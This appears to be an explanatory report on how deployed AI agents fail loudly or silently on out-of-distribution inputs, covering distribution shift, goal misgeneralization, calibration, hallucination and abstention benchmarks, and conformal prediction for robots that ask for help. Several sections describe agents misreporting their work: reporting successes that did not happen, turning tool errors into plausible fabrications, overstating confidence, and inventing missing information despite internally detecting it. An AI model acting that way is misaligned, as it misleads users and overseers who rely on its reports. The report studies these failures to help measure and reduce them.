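# Loud and silent failure of deployed AI agents on out-of-distribution inputs

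## Out-of-distribution inputs, loud failure and silent failure

An AI agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, with some autonomy, to reach a goal. This definition is close to the one in the OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, but no definition is settled. Darous (2026), in *Agentic AI*, an overview for the French data protection authority, notes that a single OECD report lists around ten. Older uses of the term cover robot vacuum cleaners and video game characters. Newer uses usually refer to a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate text) that plans a task and carries it out with tools such as a browser, a database or an email account.

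Once deployed, an agent may receive inputs unlike those in its training or tests, which are called out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Some agents respond to an OOD input by stopping, declining or asking for help, which is a loud failure. Others fail silently by guessing or by reporting a success that did not happen. Someone can usually repair a loud failure, but a silent one keeps doing damage until somebody finds it by other means.

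### Three kinds of shift

A distribution describes which inputs occur and how often. The training distribution is the one a system learned from, and the test distribution is the one people tried it on before launch. (Machine-learning papers often use "test distribution" for anything a model encounters after training, including real use.) A company can check whether a request is unlike anything in its tests, because it can read a few hundred test cases in an afternoon. Hardly anyone can show that a request is unlike anything in a large language model's training data, because there is so much of it.

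Distribution shift is a difference between the mix of data in training or testing and the mix in use. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) sorts shifts into three kinds, and an online shop's customer-service agent could encounter all three. Here, x is a customer's message and y is the right way to handle it.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the right handling of each input, p(y | x), stays the same. For example, the shop might open in Portugal, or customers might start sending photographs of receipts instead of typing order numbers, but the right response to a late parcel would not change. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime pictures and has to work at night.

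Label shift changes the proportions of different types of input. Suppose nine in ten messages ask about deliveries and one in ten asks for a refund, and then a faulty batch of kettles makes the split half and half. Refund requests still read the same way, so p(x | y) stays the same while p(y) changes. If the agent handles 95% of delivery questions and 70% of refunds correctly, its overall success rate drops from 92.5% to 82.5%, even though none of the messages are unfamiliar. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists a similar category, sub-population shift, in which only the shares of several groups of inputs change, and this probably fits request types better. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) notes that the distinction between covariate and label shift is slight, and in the kettle example the overall mix of messages, p(x), has changed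 too.

Under concept shift, the right answer to the same input changes. Formally, p(y | x) changes, while p(x) can stay the same. If the shop cuts its return period from thirty days to fourteen, the right answer to a customer who wants to return something bought three weeks ago changes from yes to no. Customers' messages may still be ordinary, so a check based only on those messages won't detect the change. The agent can answer correctly only if someone gives it the new policy.

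*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists further complications specific to agents: tools whose interfaces change, stored memories that go out of date, and working contexts longer than any in training. An agent's actions also change the environment it acts in next.

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied how real requests shift using WildChat, a public collection of messages that people sent to OpenAI's models in 2023 and 2024. They fine-tuned small open models on messages from one period, user group or region. They then tested each model on messages from a different setting, comparing its replies with those of a matching model fine-tuned on that setting. Across 192 such pairings, the model trained on the other setting lost 73% of comparisons on average, whereas an equally good model would lose about half, or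 fewer with ties. Messages differed far more between regions than between periods. On a similarity score that falls toward 0 as two sets of messages diverge, pairs of periods averaged 0.54 and pairs of regions 0.05. Another language model judged the comparisons, and a loss means only that the other reply was better, not that the losing reply was wrong. Much larger models with broader training may also be less affected by these shifts.

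### A new input is not yet a failure

An agent tested only in English may give a good answer to a customer who writes in Portuguese, and it may fail on a message much like many in its tests. Hodge and colleagues use a traffic-sign detector to distinguish three kinds of case. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions a European car was designed for. A rare European sign is within those conditions, but the training pictures barely cover it. The detector may also miss a sign because of how it was trained, even though the pictures themselves are fine. They count all three as out-of-distribution (OOD) in some sense. It seems clearer to call the last an ordinary error on a familiar input, because a deployer who screens only for unusual inputs will never catch it.

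On any input, an agent's attempt can end in a correct result, a loud failure or a silent failure. A loud failure is an error, refusal, stop or request for help that reaches someone who can act on it. A silent failure produces output that looks like success to whoever receives it. Abstention (declining to answer or act because the result may be wrong) can waste a person's time on a task that the agent would have done correctly.

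In machine learning, the contrast between loud and silent failure goes back at least to Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018). In *Failing Loudly*, they observed that one hopes well-designed software will warn about unexpected inputs, whereas learned models tend to fail silently. They compared statistical tests that could provide such warnings.

### Silent to whom

The same failure can be silent to one party and loud to another. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) defines a silent failure as a run that leaves the task incomplete without an exception, error code or unusual delay, the signals that ordinary monitoring software looks for. *FailureAtlas* (2026) explains that common monitoring tools count a request as a success if the server returns an "OK" status code within an acceptable time. If software between the user and the model drops one of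 the user's messages, the model answers without it, the reply arrives intact and on time, and the dashboard shows 100% success.

A failure may also be silent to the agent itself. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran six models through 1,920 trials, most of which included a deliberate tool fault. When the tool returned an explicit error, the agents treated it as a problem 91.3% of the time. When it returned a plausible but wrong value, they did so 58.8% of the time. Even this second figure overstates how well they detected wrong values, since they also reported problems in 26.8% of the trials where nothing was wrong.

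In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used a language model to label 100,000 WildChat conversations and found failures in 63% of them. In 79% of those failures, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Because the conversations are old, Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the opening messages to four newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, but the great majority of the remaining failures were still classed as invisible. Users who give no sign may still have noticed the failure. The most common pattern in the data is that the user abruptly leaves, and some of those users surely left because they saw that the answer was bad. In conversations with more than one user turn, the invisible share was 50%. The 79% figure is therefore better evidence of how many failures an operator would miss by waiting for complaints than of how many failures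 users don't notice.

A loud error can become silent before it reaches the user. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) uses the term "fail-plausible" for cases where a language model receives an error and turns it into fluent, believable content.

### Guessing and noticing nothing

Some silent failures happen when an agent has a sign of trouble but answers anyway. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes agents that received a warning along with tool results that looked fine but did not answer the request. Their stated confidence dropped, and many mentioned the warning, but by default they still gave a number. The rate of wrong answers after a warning was 70.1%. A short prompt that allowed "cannot be determined" as an answer cut this to 18.2%, so the agents mainly lacked permission to act on the warning. Signs of trouble may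 also exist where the output does not show them. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) compared ways to predict whether an agent's run would succeed. In all nine combinations of model and environment, the best predictor used the model's internal activations rather than its output probabilities.

Letting an agent abstain helps little if it doesn't notice that an input is unusual. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a video game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* to measure how well agents cope with new levels. The character starts at the far left, dodges obstacles and earns a reward only by collecting a coin at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on such levels by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for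 success), then moved the coin to random places. The agents ran and jumped as competently as before, but generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. They had learned to move right, which in training had always led to the coin.

Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from a failure of capability, where the agent dies or gets stuck and anyone watching can see it. Their training method uses an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates the reward still to come. They found that the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and that the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to it. The estimate might have served as an alarm, but it did not reflect the one unusual feature of the new levels.

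A success rate alone can hide this kind of failure. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 altered levels. A simple policy that only moves or jumps to the right got it in 55.50%, so the agent probably got most of its coins just because they were in its way.

The CoinRun result is old and comes from a small network trained on one game, and the flaw proved easy to reduce. Langosco and colleagues found that randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of training levels helped greatly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports that an agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost 20% of each level coped with coins anywhere, so it handled these OOD inputs well. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves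 why rare cases matter. Training only finds a policy within some margin of the best one, so if the levels that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one are rarer than that margin, a policy that pursues the wrong goal can pass as good enough. The paper proposes continuing to train on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score, which made the problem less common in experiments but did not remove it.

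The follow-up most relevant to loud and silent failure is *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). It let the CoinRun agent call on a competent second agent whenever it seemed uncertain which move to make. The agent rarely called for help when it reached the moved coin, and mostly called at the far wall, after it had passed the coin. Calling at random moments worked significantly better. Trinh and colleagues then trained a separate policy on the altered levels to decide when to call, based on the agent's internal state. This policy called 6.1% of the time with a coin present and 13.4% of the time without one, while a version that used the raw image called 11.4% and 0% of the time. They suggest that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. If so, no threshold on the agent's uncertainty would have identified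 the right moment to call.

Agents can also behave predictably on OOD inputs, which makes wrong behaviour hard to tell from right behaviour by watching. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to seek coloured shapes in mazes, then offered them pairs of objects, some in colours and shapes absent from training. A single score per object predicted which of the two an agent would reach more often in 89.73% of held-out pairs, and the agents' training history explained much of the pattern.

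### Calibration, discrimination and coverage

For agents that give confidence scores, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two aspects of the scores' quality, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. For example, about 80% of the tasks given 80% confidence should succeed. Calibration error is the average gap between mean confidence and success rate across groups of tasks with similar stated confidence, weighted by group size. An error of 0 is perfect. Discrimination is how well the scores separate successes from failures. It is measured as the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

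Coverage is the share of tasks that the agent completes itself rather than declining or handing over. It depends on the score and on the threshold the deployer sets.

Three hypothetical agents each face the same 100 requests, of which 60 are easy and 40 are hard. Each agent would get 54 of the easy requests and 16 of the hard ones right if it attempted them all. An agent hands over any request on which its confidence is below 50%, and nothing else reveals a wrong answer.

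| Agent | Confidence on easy / hard requests | Calibration error | Discrimination | Coverage | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% / 70% | 0 | 0.50 | 100% | 30 |
| B | 95% / 85% | 0.21 | 0.79 | 100% | 30 |
| C | 90% / 40% | 0 | 0.79 | 60% | 6 |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but its score is useless. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this is true of any constant confidence equal to the success rate. Agent B ranks requests exactly as well as Agent C but overstates its confidence, which therefore never falls below the 50% threshold. With a 90% threshold, B would act exactly as C does, but a deployer could know this only from a record of how B's past attempts turned out. Agent C avoids 24 silent failures by handing over 40 requests, 16 of them needlessly.

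A score that looked accurate in testing can become inaccurate after a shift. If hard requests rise from 40 to 80 in every 100, the success rate falls to 50% while A's score stays at 70%. C's scores remain accurate as long as the difficulty of each kind of request doesn't change. After a concept shift, such as the new return period, C's scores may also be wrong.

Exaggeration like B's is common in practice. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), three models, all of which now have successors, attempted coding tasks and then estimated whether they had succeeded. GPT-5.2-Codex estimated a 73% success rate when the actual rate was 35%, Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77% against an actual 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% against an actual 27%. Training can reduce the gap. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), researchers rewarded an agent in a simulated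 household for confidence that matched the outcome, and its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 with no loss of task success. The agent mainly got better at recognizing from the first step which tasks it would fail. Telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task remained harder.

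## Language models that guess or decline to answer

When a language model doesn't know an answer, it can say so, which is a loud failure, or it can guess. A wrong guess is usually a silent failure. AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, measures how often models admit they don't know and how often they guess. Because outsiders can't search a model's training data, the test can't distinguish questions outside the training distribution from familiar ones whose answers the model failed to retain. A confident wrong answer does the same harm to the person asking in both cases.

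### The AA-Omniscience test

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An automated agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or discarded those that were ambiguous or too easy. Each question has one short, exact answer. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced this set with version 1.1, dropping questions that had become too easy or were already public. The new version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

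Models answer from memory, without web search or other tools. According to the prompt, admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. In the original version, another language model graded each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question asking for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain without checking a source counts as not attempted.

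Three scores come out of these grades:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The "hallucination rate" is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions not answered correctly (incorrect, partly correct and not attempted together).
- The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. It runs from −100 to 100.

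Hallucination rates differ widely among leading models. Artificial Analysis' November 2026 article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. (The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers.) The company's October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort. The leaderboard on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page shows 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, both at high effort.

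Suppose two models each answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. Of the remaining 300, the first model answers 59% (177) incorrectly and declines or half-answers the other 123. The second answers only 4% (12) incorrectly and declines or half-answers 288. The two models have the same accuracy, but the first gives its users almost fifteen times as many wrong answers.

The rate can mislead when models differ in how much they know. A model with 600 right answers, 100 wrong ones and 300 refusals has a rate of 25%. If it learns the answers to 200 of the questions it declined, it has 800 right answers, 100 wrong ones and 100 refusals. Its rate doubles to 50%, although it makes no more errors. A high rate therefore makes a very knowledgeable model look somewhat worse than it is.

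Rates from different publishers may not be comparable either. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a "hallucination rate" of 4.2% and then, within hours, 2%. That rate comes from a different measure, so it isn't comparable with Artificial Analysis's numbers.

### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces guessing to two stages of training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. It can learn spelling from patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so the model can know it only if it appeared in that text. Kalai and colleagues prove that generating valid statements is harder than recognizing them, in the sense that a model's error rate when generating statements is at least about twice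 its error rate when used to sort an even mix of valid statements and random errors.

If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This builds on an old statistical result that the share of things seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next thing will be new. The bound holds even if the training text contains no errors, but it assumes a weak form of calibration, which pretraining tends to produce. Kalai and colleagues also list out-of-distribution prompts as a separate cause of error, for example a question about whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier.

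Later training is supposed to remove such errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers who use these scores to choose between versions of a model will tend to choose the version that guesses.

If a correct answer earns 1 point while an error and an abstention both earn 0, a model whose best answer has probability p of being right has an expected score of p for answering and 0 for abstaining. Guessing therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the answer has any chance of being right, and the same expected score when it has none.

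Now let each error cost L points. The expected score for answering becomes

p − (1 − p)L

The expected score for answering is above 0 when p(1 + L) > L, or p > L/(1 + L), where p is the probability that the answer is right and L is the penalty for a wrong answer. To make this true only above a chosen confidence t, a tester sets L = t/(1 − t). A penalty of 1 point sets the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75%, and a penalty of 9 at 90%. The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 75% as 2. The AA-Omniscience net score has a penalty of 1, so answering raises the expected score whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong.

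An agent can use the same rule to decide whether to act or ask a person for help. Let D be how much worse an error is than a correct result, and let h be the loss from asking, assuming the person gets it right. If the agent has probability p of being correct, acting alone has an expected loss of (1 − p)D. The agent should therefore act only if (1 − p)D < h, or p > 1 − h/D. If a mistaken refund costs a shop £60 and a colleague's attention costs £3, the agent should act alone only when it is more than 95% confident.

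The threshold for answering is lower when errors do little harm. A failed attempt at code, for example, may do little harm if a test exposes it immediately. Artificial Analysis (2025) made a similar distinction when it launched AA-Omniscience, saying that attempts that might not work are useful in writing new software features but that a model should never make up facts.

All of this requires p to be accurate, and models often overestimate it. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument published in *Nature*, tested what models do when the prompt states the scoring. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all of which now have successors, were given 4,326 short factual questions. The models abstained more as the stated reward for abstaining rose, but not enough. At the equivalent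 of penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by declining every question.

The same experiment shows how a scoring rule can hide an improvement. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer twice and abstain if its two answers disagreed. On plain accuracy this looked like a step backwards, because it removed some right answers along with the wrong ones. Once the prompt stated the scoring, the method beat the ordinary model at every penalty. (With no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.)

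The incentive argument seems right about what accuracy tests reward. It does less to explain why one leading model has a rate of 4% and another 59%, when their developers compete on many of the same benchmarks. Developers evidently have a good deal of choice. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, also argues that fabrication is not inevitable, because a model can always abstain.

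The incentives have also begun to change. Artificial Analysis's October 2026 version of its Intelligence Index bases 10% of a model's overall score on accuracy on AA-Omniscience and another 5% on a low hallucination rate. Several of the index's other tests are still pass-or-fail.

### Questions that have no answer

Every AA-Omniscience question has an answer, but people also ask questions that nobody could answer as worded. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give her dog when the prescription is 5 mg per kilogram. The right dose depends on the dog's weight, which the owner hasn't mentioned. A model fails silently if it assumes a weight and names a dose.

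AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones. The questions cover six situations:

- nobody knows the answer
- the question rests on a false premise
- the answer may have changed since the model's training
- the answer depends on personal opinion
- the context lacks a necessary detail
- the user's intention is unclear

Kirichenko and colleagues made the unanswerable versions of three mathematics and science datasets by deleting everything before each final question. A word problem about a baker's morning might become "How many loaves are left?" Such questions are probably OOD relative to most reasoning training, where exercises nearly always have a solution.

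The study covered 20 models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025. A small language model judged whether each reply was an abstention, and its verdicts matched human labels on 88% of a sample. The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained.

Recall ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on a set of medical questions. Larger models had hardly any advantage. For example, Meta's Llama 3.1 abstained about as well with 8 billion parameters as with 405 billion.

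Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention was 24% worse on average in two models trained to reason, that is, to work through a problem at length before answering, than in the ordinary models they were made from. The two were a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on the output of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, and s1.1, made from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B. Abstention was worse even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training had made s1.1 more accurate. Letting s1.1 reason for up to 4,096 tokens (word fragments) instead of 512 raised its accuracy further but left its abstention unchanged on one dataset and made it worse on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 at different effort settings were mixed.

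Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the reward is the cause. Reasoning training often rewards a model for reaching an answer that a program can check. If every exercise has such an answer, the model is never rewarded for answering "this can't be determined", which is the zero-penalty case from the previous section applied during training. They found some direct support in Tülu 3, a model whose developers released copies from successive stages of training. Abstention got worse after the stage that used rewards for checkable answers. An earlier stage, in which the model learned from example conversations, also sharply reduced abstention on questions with missing context, perhaps because few of the examples were of that kind.

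The reasoning models often detected that information was missing. Their reasoning contained more expressions of doubt than their final replies, which were still definite, and they sometimes invented the missing information. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have an internal representation of whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. This is more hopeful than the case of the CoinRun agent, whose internal state apparently did not represent the coin at all, because better prompts or training can draw on a representation the models already have.

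A system prompt (standing instructions that a deployer gives a model) describing when to abstain raised recall in both ordinary and reasoning models without causing many more needless abstentions. Tool-using agents likewise guessed less when told they could answer "cannot be determined". Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that prompting fixes the models' underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty.

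The 24% figure is not a reliable estimate for the models of late 2026, because it comes from two mid-sized open models and developers have since had time to train for abstention. The low hallucination rates of the Gemini 4 models at high effort suggest that a model can combine extended reasoning with abstention. This evidence is limited, because AA-Omniscience tests whether a model can detect gaps in its own knowledge. A model could do that well and still fail to detect that a question omits the dog's weight.

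### Declining too much

A low hallucination rate can be worthless, because a model that declines every question has a rate of 0%. On Artificial Analysis's leaderboard for the earlier version of the test, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%. It is a tiny model that presumably knows few of the answers and declines nearly everything. Do the Gemini 4 models also decline nearly everything?

The published figures allow a partial check. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the rest can be worked out from the net score and either the accuracy or the hallucination rate. The table shows the results for the three highest-scoring models on the leaderboard around the start of November 2026. The numbers are approximate, and rows may not add up to 100% because of rounding.

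| Model and effort | Net score | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 54 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 48 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, maximum | 46 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |

Gemini 4 Carbon gives fewer correct answers than either Claude model, but it also gives fewer wrong answers, and that difference is larger. It gives about 7 fewer right answers per 100 questions than Claude Opus 5.5 and about 13 fewer wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the leaderboard and the highest hallucination rate of the three models.

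Gemini 4 Argon, with its rate of 4%, does not have one of the top three net scores. Its net score is therefore at most 46, so it gets no more than about 48% of the questions right. Out of 1,000 questions, it would give at most about 480 right answers and at least 20 wrong ones, and would decline or partly answer roughly half. The earlier example of 700 right answers and 12 wrong ones overstates its accuracy. Unlike MiniCPM5-1B, Argon still answers many questions correctly, but its caution comes with much lower coverage.

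Abstention also explains most of the progress at the top of the leaderboard over the past year. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, the earlier leader, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, had an accuracy of 54%, a hallucination rate of 88% and a net score of 13. That is about 40 wrong answers per 100 questions. Gemini 4 Carbon gets about 5 more questions right per 100 and gives about 36 fewer wrong answers. The question set changed between the two results, but Artificial Analysis found that this lowered net scores by only 2 points on average.

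The net score discourages excessive declining by giving no points for an abstention, so a model can only score well by answering correctly. This did not work very well when models were weaker. Jackson and colleagues pointed out that a model that declined every question would have scored 0, enough for fourth place among the 36 models they tested in 2025. They suggested that a later version might deduct half a point for an error instead of a full point.

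The ranking depends heavily on the penalty for errors. With no penalty, Claude Fable 5.1 would come first. At half a point per error, all three models in the table would score 56 or 57. At 9 points per error, only Gemini 4 Carbon would stay above zero, although the Claude models might well decline more often if the prompt announced such a penalty. Kalai and colleagues criticize net scores in general on the same grounds, that a 50% threshold doesn't suit every use. A deployer needs the separate shares of correct, wrong and declined answers, because the right penalty depends on how much harm an error would do in that deployment.

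AbstentionBench checks for excessive declining by including answerable questions and measuring precision, the share of a model's abstentions that were appropriate. Precision was generally high, so the models of that period erred mainly by answering questions they should have declined.

Newer tests in other formats also let models decline to answer. The Decision Index v2.1 from Artificial Analysis includes multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, with an added option to decline. Multiple choice increases the incentive to guess, since a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. The index also includes a version of AA-Omniscience adapted for models that make decisions, and Nvidia's tool-calling test, When2Call.

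None of the AA-Omniscience scores measures how many of the declined questions a model would have got right. A tester could find out by asking those questions again and telling the model to make its best guess. If the model then gets 5% of them right, declining was the better choice, but if it gets 60% right, it was withholding useful answers, at least for any user whose threshold is below 60%.

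## Robots and coding agents that ask for help

A robot or coding agent that is unsure what to do can ask the person who set the task. Unlike a refusal, a good question often leads to a finished task, but every question interrupts someone, so the agent needs a way to decide when to ask. KnowNo, a 2023 method for robots, uses a threshold with a statistical guarantee. Coding agents mostly rely on the model's judgement.

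### How KnowNo decides when to ask

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, give the example of a person who tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. KnowNo handles the request in four steps:

1. A language model reads a text description of the scene and the instruction, then proposes four possible next actions. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
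2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which of the five is right. The probability it gives each letter serves as its confidence in that option. (Scoring the full sentences would favour short ones, because each extra word lowers a sentence's probability.)
3. The software keeps every option whose confidence reaches a fixed threshold.
4. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person, who picks the right option or stops the robot if the right one isn't there.

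The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns a model's confidence scores into a set of answers with a guaranteed chance of including the right one. It requires a calibration set, which is a collection of N tasks that people have labelled with the right action. Each task gets an error score, equal to 1 minus the model's confidence in the right action. Let ε be the failure rate the user will accept. Sort the error scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position

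k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. If that score is q, then the set C for a new task contains every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q, and

P(the right option is in C) ≥ 1 − ε

Suppose there are nine calibration tasks and the user accepts a failure rate of 20%. Then k = ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, so the eighth-lowest error score sets the threshold. Say the model's confidence in the right action on the nine tasks was 95%, 90%, 85%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 50%, 35% and 10%. The eighth-lowest error score is then 1 − 0.35 = 0.65, and the robot keeps every option with at least 35% confidence. If the model gives the plastic bowl 55% and the metal bowl 38%, both stay in the set and the robot asks. If it gives them 90% and 5%, the robot microwaves the plastic bowl without asking. If no option reaches 35%, the set is empty and the robot asks for help.

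The guarantee follows from counting. If the new task comes from the same source as the nine calibration tasks, its error score is equally likely to fall in any of ten positions relative to theirs. In eight of those positions it is no higher than 0.65, so the right option is in the set. The guarantee holds even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated. High error scores on the calibration tasks lower the confidence an option needs to stay in the set, so the robot keeps more options and asks for help more often.

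Only some of the remaining failures are silent. If the only option that survives is wrong, the robot carries it out without asking, which is a silent failure. If several options survive and all are wrong, the person can see this and stop the robot. The user's chosen ε is therefore an upper limit on silent planning errors.

The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets one might have drawn, so with only nine tasks, the true failure rate could by bad luck be well above 20%. Ren and colleagues used 400 tasks and a stricter calculation, whose guarantee has a 99% probability of holding for the particular set drawn. They scored each multi-step calibration task by the step where the model had the least confidence in the right action, so that the guarantee covers the whole plan. Labelling 400 tasks took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for multi-step ones.

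### What the robot trials found

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on real robots with PaLM-2L, a Google language model. In one trial, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, only some of which appeared in its instructions. In another, a mobile robot in an office kitchen handled ambiguous requests such as the one about the bowl. The comparison method, Simple Set, adds options from highest to lowest confidence until their combined confidence reaches a chosen level. Ren and colleagues tuned it to match KnowNo's planning success, so the methods differed mainly in how often they asked for help.

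| Trial and target | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Trials with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| | No help | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Office kitchen, 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | No help | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo reached its target for planning in both trials, but it needed a lot of help. Many of the tasks were ambiguous by design, so a robot in an ordinary kitchen might ask for help less often. The guarantee covers the choice of action but not whether the robot carries it out, as the gap between planning and completion in the kitchen shows. It also assumes that the person always answers correctly.

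When Ren and colleagues replaced PaLM-2L with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in the kitchen tasks, without running the robot, planning success stayed at 87%, but the share of tasks in which KnowNo asked for help rose to 86%. GPT-3.5 was biased toward certain answer letters, which made its confidence scores less informative. The less informative scores led to more questions, which are loud, rather than more mistakes.

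### Tasks unlike the calibration tasks

Conformal prediction requires the calibration tasks and the new task to be exchangeable. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) defines this as every ordering of their scores being equally likely. The condition holds when all the tasks are drawn independently from one distribution, but usually not when the robot moves to a new building.

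The robot in the worked example might move from the kitchen to a workshop, where the right action reaches the 35% confidence needed to enter the set in only 50% of tasks, although the user still expects 80%. If the model is 90% confident in a wrong action, the robot takes it without asking for help. The workshop tasks are OOD relative to the calibration tasks, even if the language model's training data covered workshops.

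According to *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025), prediction sets built this way can be misleading after a distribution shift. In an example from *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022), prediction intervals were supposed to contain the true value 90% of the time, but their coverage fell far below that level for a long stretch as the data drifted.

Some shifts do no harm. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) trained a small language model to produce smaller prediction sets, so that it would ask for help less often. They calibrated it for a 95% success rate on missions involving keys, balls, boxes and doors in a simulated grid. They then tested it, without recalibrating, on 80 missions in a smaller grid with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars. The model produced correct plans for 98.1% of these missions and asked for help at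 6% of steps. A version with ordinary training also met the target, at 95.1%, but asked for help at 11.7% of steps. The kinds of mission were the same in both grids, so this was a fairly mild covariate shift, but no mathematical guarantee covered the result.

Several groups have tried to restore a guarantee after a shift. Rahaman (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, assumes that the shift depends on something a robot can measure, such as traffic density. A generative model produces synthetic calibration data for the measured value, and the method widens the resulting predictions to allow for errors in the synthetic data. The method should help when traffic is heavier than before, but not with a change that nobody thought to measure.

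Another approach adjusts the threshold during use. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, taught a robot arm to wipe a line with a straight stroke, after which the human expert switched to a zigzag. This is a concept shift, because the right movement changed while the drawing stayed the same. The robot predicts a range of movements and asks for help when the range is wide. In its simplest form, the update after each piece of feedback is

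new q = old q + γ(miss − α)

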